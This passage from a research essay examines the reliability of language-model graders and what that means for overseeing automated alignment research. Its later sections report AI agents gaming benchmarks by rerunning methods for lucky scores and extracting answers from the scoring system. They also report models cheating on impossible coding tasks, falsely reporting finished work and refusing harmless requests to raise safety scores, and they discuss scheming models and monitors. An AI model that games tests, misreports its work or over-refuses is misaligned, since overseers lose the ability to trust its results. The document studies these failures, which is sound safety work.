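The study also needs six wordings of the prompt that differ in phrasing, order and format. There seems to be no standard way to confirm that wordings are equivalent. Two or three experts could compare them, before seeing any scores, for differences that would change the score a proposal deserves. The funder can add a seventh version with a real change, such as a missing warning against trivial contributions, to check that the experts notice it.

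Four models from different companies then grade every proposal twice under each of the six wordings, which takes 100 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 4,800 calls. The funder has to turn off caching, or the second run may return the first run's answer. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. At those prices, 4,800 calls with 4,000 tokens of input and 500 of output each would cost about $94.

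Expert time costs far more. Three experts who spend ten minutes on each of 50 proposals need 25 hours in total. The funder should choose the 50 at random, and the experts should score them before talking to each other. If the grader's correlation with the experts' average is .40, the 95% confidence interval runs from .14 to .61 with 50 proposals and from .22 to .55 with 100, so having the experts rate all 100 is worthwhile if the funder can afford it.

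### How many models and wordings?

The funder estimates all eight variance components described earlier, from the proposals' own variance to the variance between runs. Their precision depends on how many conditions the study samples. For a facet with $k$ conditions and an estimated variance of $\hat\sigma^2$, the 95% interval is roughly

$$\frac{(k-1)\,\hat\sigma^2}{\chi^2_{.975}} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{(k-1)\,\hat\sigma^2}{\chi^2_{.025}}$$

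where the denominators are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. This assumes that the effects follow a bell curve and that other noise is small.

| Conditions | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 to 39 |
| 4 | 0.32 to 14 |
| 6 | 0.39 to 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 |

Four models are therefore far too few to estimate how much severity varies among models in general. A funder that uses a pass mark should either test more models or treat its four as fixed and limit its claims to them. Four models are more adequate for a ranking, because the interval for the item-by-model component extends less than 20% on either side of the estimate. This assumes that other models would disagree about as much as these four do. Two runs are enough because the study has 2,400 pairs of them.

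The funder can calculate intervals for the coefficients themselves with a *bootstrap*. This means drawing 100 proposals at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, keeping all 48 scores of each proposal together, and recalculating the coefficient. After 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) calculated the intervals in *CyclicJudge* by resampling test questions in the same way. The interval shows how much the coefficient might vary with a different set of proposals, but not with different models, so the funder should also repeat the analysis with each model left out in turn.

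### Where to spend the next call

If the funder uses two wordings, two models and one run, and the study finds the same variance components as Kishore's simulated data, the four calls per proposal give a generalizability coefficient of .88. The table shows the effect of each possible addition to this design.

| Addition | Extra calls per proposal | $E\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A third model | 2 | .91 |
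| A third wording | 2 | .90 |
| A second run | 4 | .89 |

Running the same prompt on the same model again is never the best use of a fixed number of calls if equally good models or equivalent wordings are available, because a call with a new model or wording averages out the variation between runs just as well.

Sometimes more calls are the wrong remedy. If the models differ mainly in severity, the funder can subtract each model's average difference from the experts. And if the grader is already consistent but disagrees with the experts, averaging will hardly help. Let $c$ be the grader's correlation with average expert opinion, after correcting for the noise in the experts' ratings. With unlimited models, wordings and runs from the same pool, it would rise to

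$$c_\infty = \frac{c}{\sqrt{E\rho^2}}$$

Suppose $c$ is .40. If the coefficient is .50, unlimited calls would raise the correlation to .57. If the coefficient is .90, they would raise the correlation only to .42, and the funder would do better to revise the rubric or train a grader on experts' ratings.

### Modeling severity and bias

Variance components show how much wordings differ, but not how. One wording may be harsher than another, or it may distinguish less sharply between weak and strong proposals. Item response theory, which test developers use to analyze exam questions, can separate the two. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* treats each wording as an exam question and each item as a pupil. The probability that item $i$ gets at least $k$ under wording $w$ is

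$$P(X_{iw} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_w(\eta_i - \tau_{wk})}}$$

This extends the earlier threshold equation for an item of quality $\eta_i$ by giving each wording its own thresholds $\tau_{wk}$ and its own $\alpha_w$. A harsh wording has high thresholds, and a wording that barely distinguishes weak items from strong ones has a low $\alpha_w$.

The analysis needs ratings of every item under every wording, and it can't estimate the threshold for a score that the grader never gives. None of the seven models tested on text and images was acceptably consistent on every criterion. More detailed instructions generally made scores less sensitive to wording. Asking models to reason first reduced this sensitivity further in some but increased it in GPT-4o-mini on all five criteria tested.

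The main weakness is that the paper fits the equation to one model at a time, so $\eta_i$ is quality as measured by that model's scores, including their biases. The comparison with people doesn't fully correct for this, because it measures the distance between two distributions of estimated quality without matching them item by item. A grader that reversed the experts' ranking could still get a perfect result. The distances were broadly similar for text and images, although the models' scores correlated with human scores at about .2 to .5 for text and close to zero for images.

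A funder may also want to compare two systems that generate proposals while checking whether its graders are biased toward one of them. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from AISI, do both in one equation:

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{system}} + \beta_{\text{grader, system}}$$

Here $\phi$ determines how likely each score is. The second term captures a grader's general severity, and the third captures how good the system is. The last term is large if a particular grader favors a particular system, for example because of self-preference. Researchers can add a term for the length of the text. The analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every term. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, the analysis also works for pass/fail verdicts and counts of mistakes.

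In one example, Krippendorff's alpha between human and model graders was below zero, meaning they agreed less than expected by chance. Alpha was much higher after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's general severity, so the graders had mostly disagreed about how generous to be. The method requires scores from several graders, including people, for the same items. All the examples use simulated data, however, so they don't show how well the method works on real research. The equation also can't establish whether an effect is a bias. If longer proposals score higher, they may be better, and only the experts' ratings can help determine whether they are.

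### Altered copies

Changing a proposal in a known way is a more direct test for bias. The Judge Reliability Harness, free software from RAND, has a model rewrite graded items. The score should stay the same if a rewrite changes only the layout, wording or length, but it should change if the rewrite reverses the correct verdict, much like the planted errors discussed earlier. A person can check each rewrite before the graders score it. The software needs only a few items with trusted scores.

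Dev and colleagues tested four models as graders. On school essays with six score levels, the graders gave the expected score 37% to 53% of the time on average, compared with 60% to 79% on two safety benchmarks where most verdicts were yes or no. The researchers conclude that layout changes disrupt graders more than paraphrasing does.

The essay results don't support that conclusion well, because the graders were unreliable even when nothing had changed. The success rate was only 38% for exact duplicates of the essays, compared with 35% to 53% after layout changes. Each of these three benchmarks also supplied only ten source items. A funder that uses this method should include unaltered copies, count only the additional changes in score as an effect of the rewriting, and use more than ten proposals.

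### Saving calls and expert time

Having every model grade every proposal is expensive for routine use. To compare two systems with 100 proposals each, a funder could instead rotate four models, so that each model grades 25 proposals from each system. This method, which Zhu and colleagues call CyclicJudge, takes one call per proposal instead of four, and each model's severity affects both systems equally.

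One test of rotation used MT-Bench, with five graders and three chatbots. When Qwen 2.5 7B was the only grader, Qwen's own answers ranked first, although the other graders together ranked them last. With five calls per question, rotating the graders reduced the variance of a chatbot's average score by about 30% to 35% compared with picking a grader at random for each answer. A rotation has to be planned for a fixed panel of graders, and the results apply only to that panel.

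For a funder, the main weakness of rotation is that it makes only average scores comparable. A single proposal's score still depends on how severe its grader is. For the AI-written research ideas described earlier, having a different model grade each idea would have cut the reliability of one overall quality score from .549 to about .196. Rotation is therefore suitable for comparing two ideation systems but not for choosing between proposals.

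*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) saves expert time by choosing which items experts should rate. The grader and several other models first score every item. The researchers then draw 20 random subsets and keep the one on which the grader's average correlation with the other models is closest to its average across all items. For example, if the average correlation is .60 on a full set of proposals and .48, .61 and .70 on three subsets, they would give experts the second subset.

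On stories, summaries and medical texts, this method reduced the average error in the estimated agreement with people by 18.7% and reached a given precision with 32.5% fewer ratings. But the chosen subset gave a better estimate than a random one in only 53.8% of individual trials, and in close to half of them when there were 50 ratings. The method is therefore most useful when a funder can afford only 10 or 20 ratings.

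It also assumes that a subset typical of how models agree with each other is typical of how the grader agrees with experts. This could easily fail for research, where the models may share preferences that experts don't have. The usual confidence intervals don't apply either, because the subset isn't random.

### Can the grader replace a reviewer?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison with experts into a yes/no decision. The test leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the model or that expert is closer to the remaining experts on each item. Suppose three experts give a proposal 2, 4 and 4, and the model gives it 3. When the expert who gave 2 is left out, the model wins, because its score is closer to the remaining experts' 4s.

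Let $p_m$ be the share of items on which the model is at least as close, and $p_e$ the same share for the expert. The model beats that expert if the data show with statistical confidence that

$$p_m > p_e - \varepsilon$$

and it passes if it beats at least half of the experts. The allowance $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 when the people are experts, because a model is so much cheaper. A model can therefore pass even if it loses slightly more comparisons than it wins. The test needs at least three experts and 50 to 100 items. Its main weakness for research is that noisy experts make it hard to show who is closer, so a good grader may fail.

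The test also compares the model with individual experts, each of whom has to rate at least about 30 items, whereas a grant reviewer may see only a few proposals. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by pooling the experts. For each item, it takes three human scores, replaces one at random with the model's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if the replacement lowers alpha by no more than a tenth of the distance between the human alpha and 1.

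About 100 items are often enough. On a set of photographs with known labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 cases across 20 datasets.

This test is too lenient when experts agree as little as they do about research. Suppose the model's scores have the same average and spread as the experts', two experts correlate at $\rho$, and the model correlates with one expert at $g$. The mixed panel's alpha is then about $(\rho + 2g)/3$, so with enough items the model passes if

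$$g > \rho - 0.15(1-\rho)$$

For the UK grant applications discussed earlier, $\rho$ was .24, so a model would need only .13 to pass. Gemma 3 27B reached .19, and with its scores rescaled it could pass despite being clearly worse than another reviewer. If $\rho$ is below about .13, even random scoring can pass. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that random scoring begins to pass when human agreement is below .1, and they recommend the test only when agreement is at least .2. The Norwegian funders' reviewers, at .18 to .29, were close to that minimum.

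Passing either test justifies replacing one reviewer on a panel but not the whole panel, because the panel's average is much more reliable than any one member's score.

### What to report

A report on a research grader should state:

- the decision that the scores will serve, including any pass mark;
- the full rubric and every prompt, with the exact model versions, settings and dates;
- where the items came from, how the researchers selected them, and whether people or models wrote them;
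- all the variance components with their intervals, and which facets the analysis treats as fixed;
- the coefficient for the number of models, wordings and runs that the funder will actually use;
- how well the experts agreed with each other before discussion, and how well the grader agreed with single experts and with their average;
- how scores changed for altered copies, compared with unaltered ones;
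- every model, prompt and rubric that the researchers tried and dropped.

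## What does this imply for overseeing automated alignment research?

Current model graders can screen out weak alignment research and check work against explicit criteria. But a high score from them isn't enough when a mistake could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. A team that uses a grader to pick the best of many proposals may get only about half the benefit of a perfect grader, and training a system to score well can make the grader less accurate. AI systems have found useful alignment methods in areas where experiments can test them, but they have also gamed those experiments in ways the researchers hadn't foreseen.

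### Picking the best of twenty proposals

Suppose an AI system writes 20 proposals for alignment experiments, and a team has a model grade each one once, then carries out the highest-scoring proposal. Suppose also that the scores follow a bell curve and have the same variance components as Kishore's simulated data, in which a single call has a generalizability coefficient of .74.

A single score then has a standard deviation of √1.475, or 1.21 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score will be about 2.3 points above average. But its universe score will be only about .74 × 2.3 = 1.7 points above average, because a proposal that beats 19 others has probably had some luck. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. The gap of 0.6 points would grow to 0.8 if the team chose from 150 proposals. (Kishore's scale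 ends at 5, so real scores would bunch at the top, and these figures are only an illustration.)

The team wants good research, and a high universe score doesn't guarantee that. Let $r$ be the correlation between universe scores and real quality, and assume that the remaining errors are unrelated to quality. The winner's expected quality, in standard deviations above the average proposal, is then

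$$r\,\sqrt{E\rho^2}\;m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected highest of $n$ draws, or 1.87 for 20 proposals. No one can measure $r$ directly for research, so the table assumes a value of .6.

| Grading of each proposal | $E\rho^2$ | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| One call | .74 | 0.96 |
| Five runs of one prompt and model | .78 | 0.99 |
| Unlimited runs of one prompt and model | .80 | 1.00 |
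| Four wordings with each of three models | .93 | 1.08 |
| Unlimited wordings and models | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Perfect grader | — | 1.87 |

One call gives the team about half the gain a perfect grader would, and more runs barely help. Raising $r$ from .6 to .7 would improve the single call as much as using unlimited wordings and models would. A better rubric, or a grader trained on experimental results, could therefore help the team more than extra calls. All of these gains shrink if the proposals are similar in quality, which may well be the case for 20 attempts by one system at the same question.

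### From selecting to training

Using a grader to select once from a finished list of proposals is fairly safe, because as long as its scores have some positive correlation with quality, the top-scoring proposal will on average be better than a random pick. In training, by contrast, the grader repeatedly scores the system's proposals, and the developer adjusts the system to make high-scoring ones more likely. A correlation of .6 on ordinary proposals may not hold for proposals from a system that has learned what raises the grader's scores.

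Suppose the score is the sum of quality and polish, and the two are unrelated. When a team selects from a list, the winner's advantage divides between them in proportion to their variances, so if polish hardly varies, it hardly matters. In training, the division depends on how easily the system can improve each one. If an adjustment of a given size can raise quality by $a_q$ points or polish by $a_p$ points, the fastest way to raise the score gives quality only this share of the improvement:

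$$\frac{a_q^2}{a_q^2 + a_p^2}$$

The squares appear because the system puts more of the adjustment into whatever is easier to improve, and each unit of adjustment also achieves more there. If polish is three times as easy to improve as quality, 90% of the increase in score comes from polish.

Some evidence suggests that presentation is easier for current models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written proposals with papers that researchers published in the same fields that year. In blinded expert reviews, the proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The comparison is a little unfair because published papers have already passed some selection for success.

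*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) directly tested what happens when AI systems pursue a narrow score. AI agents searched for ways to make small language models safer, and saw the score of each method they tried. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The agents saw scores from a single benchmark, where their best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two related benchmarks that they hadn't seen, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

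Three other teams tried to make a model resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. A model could score well by refusing nearly everything. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for methods that didn't. In the most extreme case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

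The agents in these experiments searched for methods but didn't change as they did so. Training a research system on a grader's scores could have a stronger effect in the same direction, because the grader's preferences would then shape the system's work on every later project.

### How errors could add up to false confidence

Bowkis and colleagues, who introduced the category of hard-to-supervise tasks described at the start, worry most about developers combining many pieces of such research. They consider a plan in which AI agents research how to align the next generation of agents, which then do the same for their successors. At each step, the developer needs an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely the new model is to be *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research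 are not scheming.

They argue that no one can safely give a powerful model a real chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the model they care about. That judgment is itself hard to supervise, so people may get it systematically wrong.

Agents trained on flawed judgments will make mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Suppose a body of work contains 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the subtle ones. After review, 5 obvious and 8 subtle errors remain, so subtle errors go from 9% to 62% of all errors. Training on reviewers' approval repeats this filtering many times.

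Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons AI errors could be harder to find than human ones. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. They may also produce more research than people can read carefully, or use arguments that people can't follow.

Even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty, the conclusion drawn from them together can be wrong when they share an assumption. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, then gets reassuring results from ten papers. A safe model would certainly have produced each result, and a scheming model would have had a 50% chance of producing each one. If the papers are independent, a scheming model would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing all ten results, and the chance that the model is scheming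 falls to about 0.02%.

But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is then 0.9/1,024 + 0.1, or about .101, and the chance that the model is scheming is

$$\frac{0.2 \times .101}{0.2 \times .101 + 0.8} = 2.5\%$$

This is about 100 times as high as the first estimate. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would only lower it to 2.4%. Repeated runs of one grader have a similar limit, because more of the same evidence can't remove an error that all of it shares.

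Model graders could make this worse. If a grader shares training data with the agents, it may accept the same mistaken theory, and its approval of all ten papers would be little evidence that they are right. Several graders could also share the bias, as the earlier section on agreement among models showed.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment research an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want agents that perform hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time, and consider two approaches. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but they would have to judge the harder task to confirm that it does. Or they could use *scalable oversight*, which often means breaking a hard judgment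 into parts that people can check. Some parts would still require difficult judgments, and existing methods don't provide a way to recombine parts whose errors are correlated.

The argument shows how false confidence could arise, but not how often it would. The paper's examples of current errors are ones people caught. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and that human research contains hidden errors too. They propose experiments that could measure the problem. In one, a team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help.

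### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

The main experiments by Chen and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by choosing problems with measurable results. They cover ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking and *sycophancy*, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken belief. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five benchmarks:

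$$\left(\prod_{b=1}^{B} \frac{x_b - x_{b0}}{1 - x_{b0}}\right)^{1/B}$$

Here $x_{b0}$ is the untrained model's result on benchmark $b$, and $x_b$ is the result after training. Each fraction is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes. A method that closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 16% on another scores 32%, while one that closes 64% and 0% scores zero. This scoring discourages the narrow success that the single-benchmark teams had.

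For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a *held-out* benchmark, one the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost every comparison, the trained models behaved better in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behavior and a model grader rates the resulting conversation.

The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety on all seven failures the researchers submitted ideas for. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores. If 150 methods were equally good, chance alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise above its true value. Messing's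 simulation of reporting the best of many set-ups shows the same effect. The held-out benchmark is better evidence because the agents couldn't optimize for it.

Optimizing the score further didn't always produce a safer model. On deception, the untrained model had an audit rating of 7.5 (lower is safer), a method from the middle of the ranking had 5.4, and the top method had 5.7. On prompt injection, moving from the middle to the top lowered the rating only from 2.5 to 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited just four methods for each failure, too few to tell whether the benefit levels off.

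### What the model graders did

Model graders in the study rated the audits and also scored the written answers in some of the benchmarks. The blog post calls each benchmark "objective" and contrasts it with a fallible human, which overlooks the errors these graders can make. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, refers more carefully to evaluations that the researchers specified in advance. Its title also adds "well-characterized" and drops "reliably".

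Graders also checked each method before training. One read the code to see whether it used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the agent's description of it. Both are narrow questions with evidence in the files, so they suit a model grader much better than the question of whether a method is promising. To protect the held-out data, the researchers stored it under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read, rather than relying on graders.

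After each run, another monitor looked for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent had rerun an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for its failure. These numbers include only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

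In another experiment, agents could train a method only if Claude Sonnet 5 considered it surprising enough. The winning methods then scored higher for novelty, at 64 instead of 39 on sycophancy and 66 instead of 42 on power seeking. In the audits, the novel method was much safer than the usual one on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy, where it was barely better than no training. The agents could resubmit rejected proposals as often as they liked, so they may partly have learned how to satisfy the grader. A novelty filter can apparently widen a search, but the team still has to test the methods that pass.

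Two larger runs show how much depended on the researchers' foresight. Agents tried to fix ten kinds of unsafe behavior at once, and the audit's model grader scored the results. Chen and colleagues expected agents to exploit refusals, so they added a check for whether a method made the model refuse too many harmless requests. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring method got 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it failed this check. The best method they accepted scored 21.6, so without the check, the rejected method would have looked more than twice as good. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the winning method passed the check by only 0.001 points.

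Chen and colleagues' check on general abilities was loose and could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods in the main experiments therefore passed, even though they all lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test whether the safety gains survive extensive further training, and that stronger researchers might have beaten the agents.

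They also identify problems that could arise if developers used this approach more widely. Agents can't optimize against a failure that has no benchmark, and some failures may be too new or rare to have one. Dangerous behavior might appear only in tasks that last for days, which would make each experiment slow. And agents that pursued high scores more aggressively could tamper with the tests or choose only favorable runs.

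An early trial was closer to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on the alignment audit, compared with 72% for the finished model. But Sonnet 5 had optimized for that audit, so the result needs to be confirmed with a different test.

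### When agents learn to beat the test

An earlier study chose a problem that resembles the supervision of AI systems smarter than people. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weak model's judgments. The measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s-w}{c-w}$$

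Here $w$ is the weak model's accuracy, $c$ is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers, and $s$ is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from the weak model's answers. If $w$ is 60%, $c$ is 80% and $s$ is 75%, the method recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and recovered .23 of the gap on a test of which chatbot answers people prefer. The agents recovered .97 in five days, for about $18,000. However, the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues say made their test set more like practice material. The .97 therefore probably overestimates how well the method would do on new data.

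Results on other tasks were mixed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered .94 of the gap in mathematics and .47 in coding. Another leading method recovered .75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system improved accuracy by only half a point, within the margin of error. Anthropic calls the method used in that trial the agents' most effective, but according to the study it had recovered .78 of the gap, well below the best. The trial therefore doesn't show that the best method would have failed too.

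The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked instead of relying on the weak model's judgments. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

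Some shortcuts even passed tests on harder questions, because the same patterns were present there. A held-out test can therefore miss a shortcut if it shares patterns with the data that the agents worked with. Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets, and conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from having ideas to designing evaluations. That conclusion also applies to model graders, since a rubric is an evaluation that agents can learn to exploit. The tricks in this study were easy to recognize once someone saw them, but an unjustified inference in a conceptual argument might be hard to recognize even for someone who has read it.

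### More hopeful views

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong study, is more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He grants that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite much work. But he thinks much alignment research can proceed without such progress, because researchers have found ways to measure results in several areas, including weak-to-strong training. In other areas, he suggests, they could write a rubric, let agents optimize for it, and revise it until it becomes hard to exploit.

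Revising a rubric works when people can see how the agents exploited it. Chen and colleagues knew what excessive refusal looked like, so they could guard against it. But if reviewers mistake a flawed argument for a good one, they have no reason to change the rubric.

Leike also suggests making up for poor research judgment by trying many ideas, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments. This is a good plan when experiments take few resources, because a result that holds up in a new experiment is better evidence than any score for the proposal. The *TASTE* benchmark, where the best model predicted researchers' preferences only 60% of the time, had no such results. Repeating an experiment also leaves its design unchanged, so it can't reveal that the experiment measured the wrong thing.

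He argues more broadly that people only need to build an AI researcher that is about as good as a human one and trustworthy enough to continue the work, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. In his view, they will still be able to read and understand what it does. This addresses the worry about arguments that no one can follow, at least at first, but does less about errors that human experts already make. A commenter on the essay adds that every part of research involves judgment calls, down to what to plot and which patterns to mention, so reviewers can't check them separately. Many of those calls probably matter little, but reviewers may not know which ones matter.

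In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three types of research by how people can check them. In "number go up" research, progress means improving a clear measure. Normal science also requires interpretation, but experiments or mathematics constrain it. In conceptual research, such as working out a strategy for future AI systems, people can judge the work only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that experiments can check, because other sciences have a good record with such work. He is more worried about conceptual research, where even experts often disagree.

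He also describes how success with experiments could help with the rest. Researchers could hide recent results in a difficult field from an AI system, then see whether non-experts can use the system to reach the same results. They could also plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people can find them with AI help. Such experiments would test an evaluation method on questions with known answers before anyone relies on it for other questions. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests, so the two sides agree on much of what to do next.

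They differ more on how much hard-to-check work is needed early on. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher without major conceptual advances. But he accepts that even then, someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk, the step Bowkis and colleagues consider most dangerous. The success of Chen and colleagues' agents supports Carlsmith's optimism about measurable problems, but it provides little evidence about that final step, which the agents didn't attempt.

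Carlsmith points out that a team can also judge the process behind a piece of work. An employer who doesn't trust a programmer's intentions has to look for deliberately hidden mistakes as well as honest ones. The finished paper alone doesn't show a model grader whether the work needs this extra check. Records of how the agent reached its results, such as abandoned experiments and earlier versions of the code, would give both model graders and people more evidence.

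### Which jobs can current graders do?

Screening out clearly weak proposals is a reasonable use of a grader, even one that is poor at finding the best proposal. In the example of the 20 proposals, a single score correlates at .6 × .86 = .52 with real quality. At that correlation, a proposal whose real quality is two standard deviations above average has about a 1% chance of being lost if the team discards the lowest-scoring fifth, and an 11% chance if it discards the lowest half. The same proposal has only a 24% chance of scoring in the top 5%. A team should still read a random few of the discarded proposals, because graders may share a bias against unusual ideas.

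Graders can also show people where to look. If models from different companies disagree about whether an experiment supports its conclusion, an expert should read it. Agreement between the models doesn't make a result safe to accept, so people also need to check a random sample of the work that all the graders approved. If experts check $n$ approved papers and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

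$$\frac{3}{nd}$$

where $d$ is the probability that an expert notices a serious error. With 100 papers and experts who notice every error, the limit is 3%. If they notice only one error in ten, it is 30%. Planting known errors among the papers would give the team an estimate of $d$, although real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, especially after training has removed those that reviewers tend to catch.

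Checking stated criteria is the most promising job for a language model grader. It can look for a missing control group, a mismatch between a paper and its code, or test data in a training set. It should point to the exact passage or line of code so that a person or a program can confirm the problem. Where software can enforce a rule, as with the locked held-out data, the team doesn't need a grader's judgment.

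The team shouldn't rely on a grader's score to decide whether a method works if an experiment can show it. The team should test the method on data that the agents have never received scores for, preferably from a new source, and use each test only a few times. When experiments are expensive, a grader can help the team decide which to run first. The team should also run some low-ranked ones to learn how often the grader's low rankings are wrong.

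People still need to decide what the experiments imply about a more powerful model and whether the combined evidence is strong enough to release it. A grader can help them prepare by listing the assumptions behind the papers and which papers depend on each one. Reviewers can then recalculate the risk as if each major assumption were wrong, as in the example of the ten papers. If most of the confidence in a model's safety depends on one untested assumption, testing it is more useful than collecting more papers that rely on it.
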